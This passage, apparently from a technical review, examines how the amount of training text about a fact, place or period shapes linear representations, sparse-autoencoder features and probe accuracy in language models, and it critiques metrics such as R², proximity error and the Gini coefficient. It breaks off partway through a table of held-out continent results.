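Both studies check only the first token of an answer, which can distort all of these results. For 54 of 91 people, OLMo 3 7B gave "University" as the first token of the university they had attended, which shows almost nothing about whether the model could name the right university. The birth and election years of presidents at first had a faithfulness of 1.00, because the tokeniser put a bare space before each number and both the map and the model were predicting the space. After this error was corrected, the scores were 0.74 and 0.79. Without the correction, the main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

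The counts are also uncertain. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, point out that a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "Buffalo" or "the team". Adding "Buffalo" to the search brings in passages about the city. In their tests, the precision of string searches fell as low as 27%, while a search based on annotated mentions stayed above 97%. Merullo and colleagues counted by matching strings, so their figure of 1,000 depends on that method.

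*LMEnt* also makes a better experiment possible because it includes a fully annotated copy of the English Wikipedia and 12 models pretrained on it, with at most 1 billion parameters each. Models of that size are practical to retrain, so researchers could remove half the mentions of a set of towns from the text, train again, and check whether the linear map disappears.

### Why frequency should matter

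The oldest explanation comes from static word embeddings, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lies close to "queen". Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved when such arithmetic works exactly. One condition is that every pair in the relation has the same value of

log [p(x, y)² / (p(x) p(y))]

where p(x, y) is the probability that the two words occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. Rare pairs rarely meet this condition, because a few sentences change the value. Five extra co-occurrences raise it by 0.47 for a pair that has 19, and by 0.003 for a pair that has 3,436. The embeddings also fit rare pairs less closely, since errors on them cost little in training.

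In Wikipedia, pairs of well-known countries and their capitals had a median of 3,436.5 co-occurrences, and vector arithmetic on static embeddings solved 95.4% of the analogies. Countries and their currencies had a median of 19, and it solved 9.2%. The same two relations still differ in OLMo 3 7B, where faithfulness is 88% for capitals and 40% for currencies. Even for static embeddings, frequency didn't fully explain accuracy. Vector arithmetic solved 87% of the analogies for adjectives and their comparatives, which had a median of 194.5 co-occurrences, but only 74% for cities and their states, which had a median of 4,483.

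Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to models that predict the next token. Such a model has a vector f for the context and a vector g for each possible next token, and

log [p(king) / p(queen)] = f · (g(king) − g(queen))

Suppose that in every context that leaves the person's sex open, the model gives "king" and "queen" the same odds as "man" and "woman". Then the differences g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same inner product with every such context's vector, so they must agree within the space those vectors span. That shared difference is a linear representation of sex. A model can match the odds only for words it has seen often enough to estimate them, so whether this representation forms should depend on data density.

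Jiang and colleagues also found that linear representations can form without matching odds. Some contexts rule out one of the two words, so the model has to push that word's probability towards zero. They proved that, in a simplified version of this task, gradient descent gradually aligns the differences for all pairs in one direction. The proof holds in the limit of infinite training. Rare pairs get few updates and presumably remain further from that limit.

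Neither theory yields a number like 1,000. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, linear structure still appeared when they left out many of the possible contexts, so gaps in the data don't always prevent it. Their proofs concern the vectors at a model's output, while a linear relational embedding starts from a subject's activation in the middle layers.

### Estimating frequency from linearity

If frequent facts have good linear maps, a good map suggests that the training text contained the fact often. Merullo and colleagues hoped that this could one day help estimate word counts for models whose corpora are secret, and they tested the idea on OLMo and GPT-J, whose corpora are public. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how often a term occurred. Its inputs were the term's faithfulness and causality scores and the language model's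 confidence and accuracy. They always tested it on relations that were not in its training data.

For OLMo-7B, about 70% of the predicted counts for the object of a fact were within a factor of ten of the true count. Predictions based on confidence and accuracy alone were hardly better than guessing the average. The method partly carried over between the models. When fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, it was within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 31% for guessing the average. When fitted on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, it was within that range for 49%, compared with 41% for guessing the average.

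It was much worse at predicting how often a subject and object occur together, the quantity that correlates most strongly with linearity. For OLMo, 68% of those predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 67% for guessing the average every time.

Individual predictions can be far off. When the subject was the star Arcturus, the forest estimated 974,550 occurrences of the constellation Boötes, but the true count was 2,817. It estimated 5,826 occurrences of Princess Diana when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The true count was 27,094.

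Such estimates might sort items into broad bands of data density, but an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten may not show which side of the OLMo-7B threshold an item is on. An estimate of 1,000, for example, could mean a true frequency of 200, which is below the threshold, or 8,000, which is above it. It would also be circular to estimate frequency from linearity and then use the estimates to show that rare facts are less linear.

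### Rare concepts in sparse autoencoders

Linear relational embeddings test relations that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told what to find. It is a small network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

The d's are the directions, and nearly all the f's are zero for any given token. A feature is a direction together with its f. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the f's. A feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens can hardly reduce the average error, so the autoencoder will tend to use its limited list of features for more common concepts.

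Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They then checked which concepts had their own feature, using 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). Common names nearly always had one, but rare names usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that still responded to at least some text. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million live features, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance.

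That is a much higher threshold than the one for linear relational embeddings. A pair with 1,000 co-occurrences in 2 trillion tokens appears once per 2 billion tokens. The names in such pairs occur more often than the pairs do, but many could pass Merullo's threshold and still be too rare for a feature of their own.

A concept without a feature can still be present in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. A model can also identify a concept by combining broader features. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

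Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a missing feature reflected a name's rarity in Claude's training data or in the autoencoders', because the two were very similar mixtures of text. An autoencoder's data plays the same role as a probe's training set, so a shortage of examples there isn't evidence about what the model represents. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised autoencoders for the rare concepts of a chosen field. If one of them finds a feature that a general autoencoder missed in the same model, the information was already in the activations.

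*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an autoencoder for an image model did not develop a feature for birds with purple underparts, and attributes this to the small number of pictures of such birds. *Position* (2025) argues that features should be reproducible and finds that whether separate training runs learn the same feature depends on how frequent the feature is.

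*C²R* (2026) found no such disadvantage for absorption, a different kind of failure in which a general feature stops responding to some of its examples because a more specific feature responds to them instead. Among features for the 26 letters in Gemma 2 2B, those for rare letters such as Q and X showed no more absorption than those for common letters. But even Q is far more common than the name of a small town, and the autoencoder had been trained with a method meant to reduce absorption.

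Continuous quantities may make rare concepts even harder for a sparse autoencoder to learn. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders on points around a circle. Two coordinates are enough to describe such points, but autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features divided the circle into ever smaller arcs, each with its own feature. If an autoencoder can keep reducing its error this way, it may do so instead of learning rarer features. Latitude and calendar time are also continuous, so an autoencoder could use many features for finer divisions of well-documented regions and periods before it learns one for a little-known town.

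## Places and dates where text is scarce

A probe for latitude or year of death can miss by a little or a lot, whereas an answer about a capital city is either right or wrong, so the probe's errors can show precision falling gradually in regions and periods with little text. Much of the evidence comes from six datasets that Gurnee and Tegmark published in October 2023 and from later work that reused their list of places.

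### Six datasets from 2023

Three of the datasets contain places, one each for the world, the United States and New York City. The other three contain dated items: historical figures with their year of death; songs, films and books with their release date; and newspaper headlines with their publication date. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted ridge probes to every layer of the three Llama 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and of six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an older open family. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models scored higher, and Llama 2 scored far above Pythia. They suspected that this gap was due to the amount of training text, since Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

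The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model. Its last two columns compare the error of a probe trained with a group included to the error of one trained without that group. The lowest possible error is 0, and random predictions have an error of 0.5.

| Dataset | Items | R² | Group left out | Error, group in training | Error, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.911 | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
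| United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Llama 2 is much weaker than today's models, so these scores describe 2023 and may understate what current models contain.

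### New York City

Gurnee and Tegmark had expected the low score for New York, because most of its schools, churches and housing projects are obscure compared with the items in the other datasets. The largest model also had its biggest relative lead on this dataset, with an R² of 0.359 against 0.219 for the smallest Llama 2 model. They took this as a sign that big enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

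Obscurity is probably only part of the explanation. R² compares a probe's errors with the spread of the targets, and places within one city are close together. Suppose latitudes in the world dataset have a standard deviation of 25 degrees. An R² of 0.911 then corresponds to a typical error of 25 × √(1 − 0.911), or 7.5 degrees, which is about 830 kilometres. If the New York places have a standard deviation of 8 kilometres, an R² of 0.359 corresponds to a typical error of 6.4 kilometres, so the New York probe would have far smaller errors despite its lower score.

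Shared names seem to matter less than one might expect. Gurnee and Tegmark tried prompts identifying a place as in New York, partly to distinguish New York's City Hall from others, and the score hardly changed.

Even the 0.359 may be weak evidence that the model has learned where these places are. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted the same coordinates from spelling alone, using counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. This gave an R² of 0.33 for New York (uncertainty range 0.29 to 0.37). The smallest Llama 2 model scored below that range and the largest scored inside it. Some names contain a borough or a number, which may be enough to predict a rough position. The objection is weaker for the world dataset, where spelling alone reached 0.61, compared with 0.911 from Llama 2's activations.

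### What the filters removed

The world dataset leaves out places with few page views and takes all its places from English Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that this skews it towards the English-speaking world. They also noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the data than any other country. A probe could learn that a station is probably British, which would improve its predictions for British stations and worsen them for Indian ones.

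About a quarter of the place names included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", often because the place was little known or shared its name with others. Gurnee and Tegmark moved the state to the front, giving "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe would not read the activation at the state's name. But the model has still processed "Iowa" by the last token, so a probe could place the county to within a few hundred kilometres even if the model had never encountered it in training.

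For their American dataset, Gurnee and Tegmark removed towns with fewer than 500 people, thinly populated postcodes and most places that shared a name. Their headlines all come from the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020. They kept only headlines from the first ten pages of the print edition and from five news desks, so an event in Chad is in the data only if the newspaper's editors gave it a prominent place.

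The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. For each decade, Gurnee and Tegmark kept at most the 350 most famous people. They estimated fame from a person's identification number in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, and they describe this measure as imperfect. If all 300 decades had reached the limit, the dataset would contain 105,000 people. It contains 37,539, so at most 107 decades can have reached it.

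The limit keeps recent centuries from dominating the dataset even more, but it also makes centuries hard to compare. It removes everyone outside the top 350 in a well-documented decade, but nobody in a thinly documented one. If a probe did worse on the seventh century BC than on the nineteenth century AD, it could be because little text covers the earlier period, or because the earlier group includes more people who were minor even in their own time.

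### Leaving out a country or a century

To check whether the probes had only learned each country's average position, Gurnee and Tegmark trained new ones with one group missing, such as a country or a century, and tested each probe on the missing group.

The results were scored by proximity error, which is the fraction of other places whose predicted positions fall closer to a place's true position than its own prediction does. For example, if 900 out of 10,000 other places have predictions closer to Ghent's true position than the probe's prediction for Ghent, then Ghent's proximity error is 0.09.

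Leaving a country out of the probe's training data more than doubled the error for the largest model, from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a New York borough raised the error to 0.433, not far from random. The smallest Llama 2 did almost as well as the largest on missing countries, with an error of 0.170. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction relative to other countries but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that yes-or-no features for regions larger than countries could produce the same result.

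Leaving out a century made almost no difference (0.115 against 0.119). This is an easier test, because most missing centuries have a neighbour on either side. A probe trained on the twelfth and fourteenth centuries can place people from the thirteenth by interpolating. It can't do this for the earliest century in the data, or for a country at the edge of the map.

### Why proximity error favours isolated places

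Gurnee and Tegmark chose proximity error because a miss of 500 kilometres is more serious on the American East Coast than in Siberia. That is reasonable when the aim is to tell places apart, but it means a large miss can still score well where the dataset has few items, because few other predictions can be closer to the true location than the probe's answer.

Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, report both proximity error and distance for the same predictions. They fitted ridge probes to the activations of models that process images, and predicted where photographs of landmarks were taken. These are their median errors for Gemma 3 12B:

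| Region | Distance error (km) | Proximity error |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 753 | 0.201 |
| North America | 1,768 | 0.072 |
| Asia | 1,546 | 0.037 |
| Africa | 1,866 | 0.012 |
| South America | 3,965 | 0.025 |
| Oceania | 7,259 | 0.039 |

The probe's error in kilometres is smallest in Europe, but its proximity error is largest there. Its misses in Africa are about 2.5 times as long as those in Europe, yet its proximity error is about 17 times smaller. Locatelli and colleagues suggest that the models at least place African photographs in the correct part of the world. But the dataset's composition is enough to explain much of the difference. Europe accounts for two thirds of the landmark images and Africa for about 1%, so even when the probe misses by a long distance in Africa, few other predictions land closer to the true location.

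Proximity error has the same weakness with dates. If a probe misdates someone who died in 1700 by 300 years, the metric compares that prediction with those for everyone who died between 1400 and 2000, possibly up to 21,000 of the 37,539 people. For someone who died in 600 BC, the same miss is compared with far fewer predictions. Gurnee and Tegmark averaged their results over whole groups, so a nearly empty century counts as much as a full one and can lower the average. Errors in years for each century, or in kilometres for each country, would avoid the problem, but their tables don't include them.

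### Regional errors in larger models

In February 2024, Godey and colleagues broke down the world score by region. They used nearly the same list of places, put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" and probed the last token of the name. Their models ranged from small versions of BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 2, and R² rose with size in every family. BERT did unusually well for its size, with its large version (336 million parameters) matching a Pythia model three times as big.

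Two multilingual families, XLM-R and mGPT, scored below other models of similar size. This is surprising if more varied text means better coverage of the world. Their scores may be lower because the dataset uses English names, which make up a smaller share of a multilingual model's training text.

Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more numbers to combine. Godey and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by attaching a copy of each activation to itself, and the scores fell slightly. This test can't show whether thousands of extra, different numbers would help, because a copy adds no new information. The probe can split any weight w into two halves, which changes its penalty from λw² to 2λ(w/2)², or λw²/2, so duplicating the activation is the same as halving λ.

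As Pythia models grew, the average squared error fell on every continent, but the gap between continents did not clearly narrow. For the 1-billion-parameter model, errors were high in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and lowest around the latitudes of Europe and North America.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the models encoded nothing about location. A probe without useful information predicts the training average for every place, and in a dataset skewed towards Europe and North America that average lies in the north. If it is 35°N, the squared error in latitude is 25 for a town at 40°N and 3,600 for one at 25°S. This effect should shrink as predictions improve. Godey and colleagues found that southern places had larger errors and that the link with latitude weakened slowly as models got larger.

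Measuring a probe's location errors in kilometres might show a larger disadvantage for tropical countries than measuring them in degrees. An east–west error of 100 kilometres is 0.9 degrees of longitude at the equator and 1.8 degrees at the latitude of Oslo. When errors in degrees are squared, the same distance therefore counts four times as much in Norway as in Kenya.

### Country names, population and error

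Godey and colleagues counted country names in 3.5 million documents from the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, to relate errors to data density. They found 15 million matches, which covered 98% of the countries in the dataset. Errors tended to be smaller for places whose country's name appeared more often. The correlation was mild, and in the smallest model it was not statistically significant.

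A place's population did not correlate with the probes' error. Across countries, however, population had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of mentions in text. Godey and colleagues concluded that a minority of the world's people benefit from the models' better geographical knowledge.

Both results depend on coarse measures. Counting country names assigns the same data density to Mumbai and a village in Bihar, which could make a strong link between text and error look mild. For the population result, the page-view filter keeps a village of 300 people only if thousands of readers have looked it up, perhaps because of a battle or a famous resident. The small places in the dataset are therefore unusually well known, and population might matter in a test on ordinary villages.

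### Relative and absolute gaps

Godey and colleagues also concluded that larger models are more geographically biased than smaller ones. They based this on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For N groups with average errors x₁ to x_N, the standard formula is

Gini = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N · Σxᵢ)

The sum in the numerator runs over every ordered pair of groups. The coefficient is 0 if all groups have the same error and approaches 1 if a single group out of many has all of it. The coefficient rose with model size, both between countries and between continents. The formula printed in the paper lacks the factor of 2, so it gives twice the standard value, but this doesn't affect the trend.

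A rising Gini coefficient is compatible with improvement everywhere. Suppose a small model has a squared error of 100 for well-covered countries and 400 for poorly covered ones, and a larger model reduces these to 10 and 200. The coefficient for the small model is

(300 + 300) / (4 × 500) = 0.30

and for the larger one it is

(190 + 190) / (4 × 210) = 0.45

The error for the poorly covered countries has halved. The coefficient still rises because it depends on the ratio between the errors, which has grown from 4 to 20.

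Whether the absolute gap shrinks or grows depends on the units. In squared degrees, it falls from 300 to 190. Taking square roots gives errors of 10 and 20 degrees for the small model and 3.2 and 14.1 degrees for the larger one, so the gap in degrees widens slightly, from 10 to 11. Whether a larger model is "more biased" therefore depends on which measure matters for the purpose. Godey and colleagues' result supports the claim that well-covered regions improved by a larger percentage, but it doesn't mean that a larger model is worse for anyone.

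### Later work on representations

The probes in Locatelli and colleagues' experiments also show large regional gaps in error, measured in kilometres. All five models in their regional comparison had the smallest errors in Europe and the largest in South America and Oceania. Locatelli and colleagues point out that most of the photographs come from the Northern Hemisphere, which could harm predictions for the south. Africa and Oceania each account for about 1% of the landmark images, so they would contribute only around 50 each to the sample of 5,000. Ridge regression shrinks what it learns from small groups, so much of the error may come from the probe.

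Longitude causes a further problem in Oceania. Fiji lies on both sides of the 180° meridian, so two of its islands can have longitudes of 179° and −179°. They are 2 degrees apart on the globe, but a linear probe is trained to predict values 358 degrees apart.

Decoupes and colleagues avoided the shortage of training examples by not training a probe. For the 50 largest cities on each continent, they compared the geographic distance between each pair of cities with the distance between their representations, measured by cosine similarity. The two distances were only loosely related. In Llama 3 8B, geographic distance accounted for 27% of the variance in Asia, 18% in Europe and 8% in Africa.

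North America also had 8%, although English text covers much of it in detail. The two continents were within a percentage point or two of each other in most of the models, so data density is at best a partial explanation. Low figures are expected with this method because cosine similarity uses every number in the representation, including those related to a city's size, language or football club, while a probe can give weight to the ones that track location.

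Decoupes and colleagues also report that cities in Oceania are unusually close to the rest of the world in the models' representations. They measured this with an index:

(1 + distance between representations) / (1 + distance on the globe)

The index is low for any remote place unless its representation is also far from the others. Across eight very different models, Europe's average was between 1.23 and 1.28 times that of Oceania. This stability suggests that the index mostly reflects geography, which is the same for every model.

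*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines newer models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS, at the scale of a city. The researchers grouped locations in London and Los Angeles by the similarity of their representations and checked whether the groups formed connected areas on the map. In one configuration, the few coherent areas were mostly in places with an exceptionally high density of observations. Results also depended on how the researchers encoded locations. For Qwen and Gemma, a code in which nearby places share their first characters gave clearer areas than a plain grid, so some of the order found in these models may come from the code. For GPT-OSS, even this code did not produce a well-organised map.

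### Regional gaps in models' answers

Other researchers ask models questions and score the answers. This measures what a model can produce, but information missing from the answers may still be present in the activations.

Decoupes and colleagues gave models the names of 4,913 cities with more than 100,000 people and asked which country each was in. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

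| Model | Africa | Europe | North America | Asia | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 19 | 37 | 21 | 53 | 33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 69 | 71 | 72 | 79 | 97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71 | 71 | 78 | 81 | 93 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 66 | 61 | 74 | 75 | 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81 | 71 | 75 | 84 | 93 |

The claim that models perform worst on Africa holds for BERT and, narrowly, for Llama 2, but not for GPT-3.5 or Mistral, which scored ten and five points higher, respectively, on African cities than on European ones. Shared names make the comparison unreliable. Given only "Athens", a model will usually answer Greece, which counts as an error if the question was about the city in the American state of Georgia. The test also covers only large cities, and regional gaps may be wider for small towns.

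Oceania scores high in this test, but the image probes had errors of thousands of kilometres there. This makes it less likely that the image probes failed because text covers Oceania poorly, although the models and inputs differ and this test includes only 30 cities in Oceania.

In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2025) tested models on navigation by hiding part of a recorded GPS track and asking them to fill it in from a description of the surrounding roads. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the model's route matches the true one, with a tolerance of 10 metres. GPT-4.1 scored 67 in North America, 65 in Europe and 33 in Africa. Truong and colleagues concluded that models do worse in the Global South.

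Truong and colleagues' test set contains only two tracks from Africa, three from South America and three from South Asia. GPT-4.1 scored highest, 81, on the South Asian tracks, all of which are hikes in Bhutan. It scored 36 on the 30 Middle Eastern tracks, all from the area around Persepolis in Iran. It did as well on the 203 tracks from Southeast Asia as on those from North America. Truong and colleagues counted Southeast Asia as part of the Global North, and moving it to the South would weaken their conclusion considerably. The prompt included the local roads, so differences in the quality of the map data could also explain some of the gaps between regions.

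Performance can also vary between regions of the same country. On *CARTE* (2026), a set of questions about France, models did better on the capital region and the country as a whole than on the other regions. The order of the regions was the same across three model families, which the paper attributes to how well the pretraining data covers each region. Harder questions about some regions would also produce a stable order. Models did best on questions about institutions and government and were weak on local history and agriculture, so the mix of topics in each region's questions could also matter.

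### Thinly documented centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark's tables give a single R² for all thirty centuries of historical figures. The few people from ancient times have a large influence on that score because their dates are far from the average. If 90 of 100 people died in 1800 and 10 died in 200 BC, the mean year of death is 1600. The squared distances from the mean total 3.6 million for the recent group and 32.4 million for the ancient one, so the 10 ancient people account for 90% of the variance.

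A probe that predicts every recent date exactly and misses every ancient one by 500 years has a total squared error of 2.5 million. With a total sum of squares of 36 million, its R² is 1 − 2.5/36, or 0.93, even though an error of 500 years would place Julius Caesar in the time of Attila the Hun. Sorting people into roughly the right era is enough for a high R², and Barenholtz (2026) found in *World Properties without World Models* that even static word embeddings can do much of this.

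To learn about sparse periods, researchers would need to measure the error in years for each century, using a dataset in which people from different centuries are about equally well known. The 350-person limit doesn't make them equally well known. Researchers could instead match people by how often their names appear in an open corpus, for example by comparing a Babylonian king and a Victorian engineer with the same number of mentions. If the predicted date for the king were still less accurate, the reason might be the shortage of text about his period as a whole.

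### Events near the training cutoff

People keep writing about an event for years, in anniversary articles, court records, biographies and passing references. A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, so it contains less about the last few months before the cutoff than about earlier months, even though people wrote a great deal about those last months at the time.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a case in which Google's Nano Banana model was asked for the key events of December 2024 and replied that this date was in the future. Its documented cutoff was June 2025. This is only an anecdote, but Truong and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a model's knowledge can effectively end well before its reported cutoff.

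Truong and colleagues found no significant difference between GPS tracks recorded before and after each model's cutoff. This is weak evidence about recent events, because a track from 2025 usually follows roads that existed long before then, and the prompt described those roads.

The 2023 probing datasets end too early to test whether a shortage of text about the months before a model's cutoff affects how a probe dates events. The historical figures end in 2000, and the headlines and the songs, films and books end in 2020, while Llama 2 came out in 2023. A new test could use headlines up to the cutoff, with the same number from each month. It would also have to allow for shrinkage, which pulls estimates for the most recent dates towards the average and might by itself make a probe date an event from the final month several months too early. Comparing two models with different cutoffs on the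 same headlines would help, because shrinkage should affect both similarly, while a shortage of text would mainly affect the model with the earlier cutoff.

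## What an average score hides

Suppose a researcher tests a latitude probe on 1,000 places whose latitudes have a variance of 625, or a standard deviation of 25 degrees. For 950 of them, the probe's mean squared error is 25, so a typical miss is 5 degrees. The other 50 come from countries with little text. Their mean squared error is 400 and a typical miss is 20 degrees, enough to put Nairobi near Sudan's Red Sea coast. The mean squared error over all 1,000 places is

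(950 × 25 + 50 × 400) / 1,000 = 43.75

so R² is 1 − 43.75/625, or 0.93. If the probe had done as well on the 50 as on the rest, R² would have been 0.96. The failure costs 0.03, which is also the gap between the smallest and largest Llama 2 models on the world dataset of Gurnee and Tegmark.

The problem is visible when the 50 places are scored separately. If their latitudes have a variance of 100 and the mean squared error is 400, their R² is 1 − 400/100, or −3, so guessing their average latitude every time would have been far more accurate.

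But a group's own R² can also mislead when its places lie close together, as the New York City score did. Errors in degrees or kilometres don't have this problem.

### Variance between and within groups

Any division of the test items into groups splits their variance in two. One part comes from the differences between the groups' averages, the other from the differences among items in the same group:

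Σ(y − ȳ)² = Σ n(g) · (ȳ(g) − ȳ)² + Σ(y − ȳ(g))²

Here ȳ is the overall mean, ȳ(g) is the mean of an item's group and n(g) is the group's size. The middle sum runs over groups and the other two over items.

Suppose four towns lie at latitudes 10, 20, 30 and 40, with the first two in one country and the last two in another. The country means are 15 and 35. The total squared distance from the overall mean is 500, of which 400 is between the countries and 100 is within them. A predictor that gives every town its country's mean latitude therefore gets an R² of 0.8.

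A probe can score well even if it puts the towns within each country in the wrong order. If it predicts 16, 14, 36 and 34 for towns at latitudes 10, 20, 30 and 40, every prediction is off by 6 degrees and R² is 1 − 144/500, or 0.71. The within-group correlation detects this error because it correlates the true latitudes with the predictions after subtracting each country's mean from each set of values. The true values become −5, 5, −5 and 5, the predictions become 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the correlation is −1.

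### Static word embeddings as a floor

Barenholtz applied this analysis to the data on places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released, using activations from Llama 2 7B and Pythia 2.8B. Barenholtz compared both models with static word embeddings, which serve as a floor because they capture only which words occur together.

One of these embeddings, GloVe, gives each of 400,000 words a vector of 300 numbers, computed from 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news text. For a name such as Salt Lake City, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the three words. "Lake" has the same vector in every name, so the average doesn't depend on context. If a probe can still predict latitude from it, word associations alone can account for that much of the score.

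Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why a latitude can be there at all. Static embeddings approximately reproduce, for every pair of words, the quantity

log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

which is high when two words occur together more often than chance. Suppose that for place names it depends only on the distance between the places. Karkada and colleagues proved, for evenly spaced places on a map that wraps around, that the embeddings then consist of waves across the map. The strongest components are the slowest waves. A weighted sum of a few of them approximates latitude, much as a few terms of a Fourier series approximate a straight line.

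The faster waves add precision slowly. In two dimensions, the theorem's bound on the squared error falls with the square root of the number of components, so halving the bound takes about four times as many components. A few strong components therefore give a place's rough position, but its exact position depends on many weak ones, which are presumably the first to be lost when text is scarce.

Rough position is hard to remove from text statistics. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics on how often the names of months occur together in Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words like "ski" occur more often with some months than others. Similarly, a little-known town could get roughly the right position from text that never mentions its neighbours. Barenholtz looked for words that might indicate the positions of places in this way. The vectors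 for eastern place names were closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", western names to American universities such as Purdue, and southern names to "dengue" and "Madagascar".

The table gives the results on 6,690 held-out places and 7,316 held-out people. The last row shows the score from always guessing the average for each item's true country or century.

| Source of predictions | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | R², year of death | Correlation within centuries |
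|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| True group's average | 0.96 / 0.97 | – | 1.00 | – |

Llama 2 scores well above the floor, and the gain doesn't come merely from combining the tokens in a name. When Barenholtz averaged the vectors Llama 2 assigns to those tokens before any processing, R² was only 0.53 and 0.60 for the two coordinates.

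The floor depends on which places are tested. In an earlier version of the paper, the same two embeddings reached 0.66 to 0.87 on the coordinates of 100 well-known cities, though with only about 20 cities in the test set. The comparison on the larger dataset leaves out about 15% of the places, many of them probably obscure, because GloVe has no vector for any word in their names. Including them lowers Llama 2's R² only from 0.88 to 0.87, so the pooled score barely reflects how the probe did on them.

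People disagree about what the floor implies about language models, and they did so before Barenholtz's paper. In a comment on *there is a globe in your llm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern pointed out that people can argue from the same fact in either direction. If word embeddings obviously have no model of the world, then reading geography from a language model is no evidence that it has one. If readable geography is evidence of such a model, then word embeddings have a crude one too. Karkada and colleagues' account gives the second reading some support, since it holds that the locations of places shape the word statistics.

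### Sorting by country and century

In these data, a place's country accounts for 96% of the variance in its latitude and 97% in its longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark had feared that a probe might simply put every place at its country's centre. Such a probe would therefore score higher than the R² of 0.91 they reported for their largest model.

The century in which a person died accounts for 99.6% of the variance in year of death. Arithmetic almost guarantees such a high share, because deaths spread evenly over a century would have a standard deviation of 100/√12, or 29 years, while the standard deviation of the whole dataset is more than 400 years. A probe that identifies the right century but can't distinguish 1810 from 1890 could therefore lose less than 0.01 in R².

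Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage over static embeddings lies mostly in coarse sorting. The evidence includes the low within-group correlations and a test that replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the item's true country, which discards any information the probe had captured about differences within the country. R² for Llama 2 rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Averaging by century instead raised it from 0.78 to 0.94.

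These results are weaker evidence against a map than they look, because a model with a real but blurred map would produce much the same ones. Take the latitude variance of 625 again. The 4% of it within countries is 25, and an R² of 0.88 leaves a mean squared error of 75. If the probe read a continuous map with random errors of that size, the expected correlation within countries would be

√(25 / (25 + 75)) = 0.5

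The observed 0.35 is lower, but not dramatically so. For longitude the same calculation gives 0.45 against an observed 0.23, a larger shortfall.

Replacing predictions with country averages would also improve the score of a map that had detail within countries but was blurred by random errors. These errors would largely cancel in the average, so the error left for each place would be roughly its distance from its country's centre. The mean squared error would fall from 75 to about 25, and R² would rise to 0.96. Barenholtz's two results therefore establish that the probe's errors are large compared with most countries, but not that the model has nothing finer than countries.

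### Held-out continents and periods

A stricter test keeps a whole group out of the probe's training data. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn. The table gives the median error in degrees for each omitted continent, first for latitude and then for longitude.

| Continent left out | Places | GloVe | Llama 2 7B |
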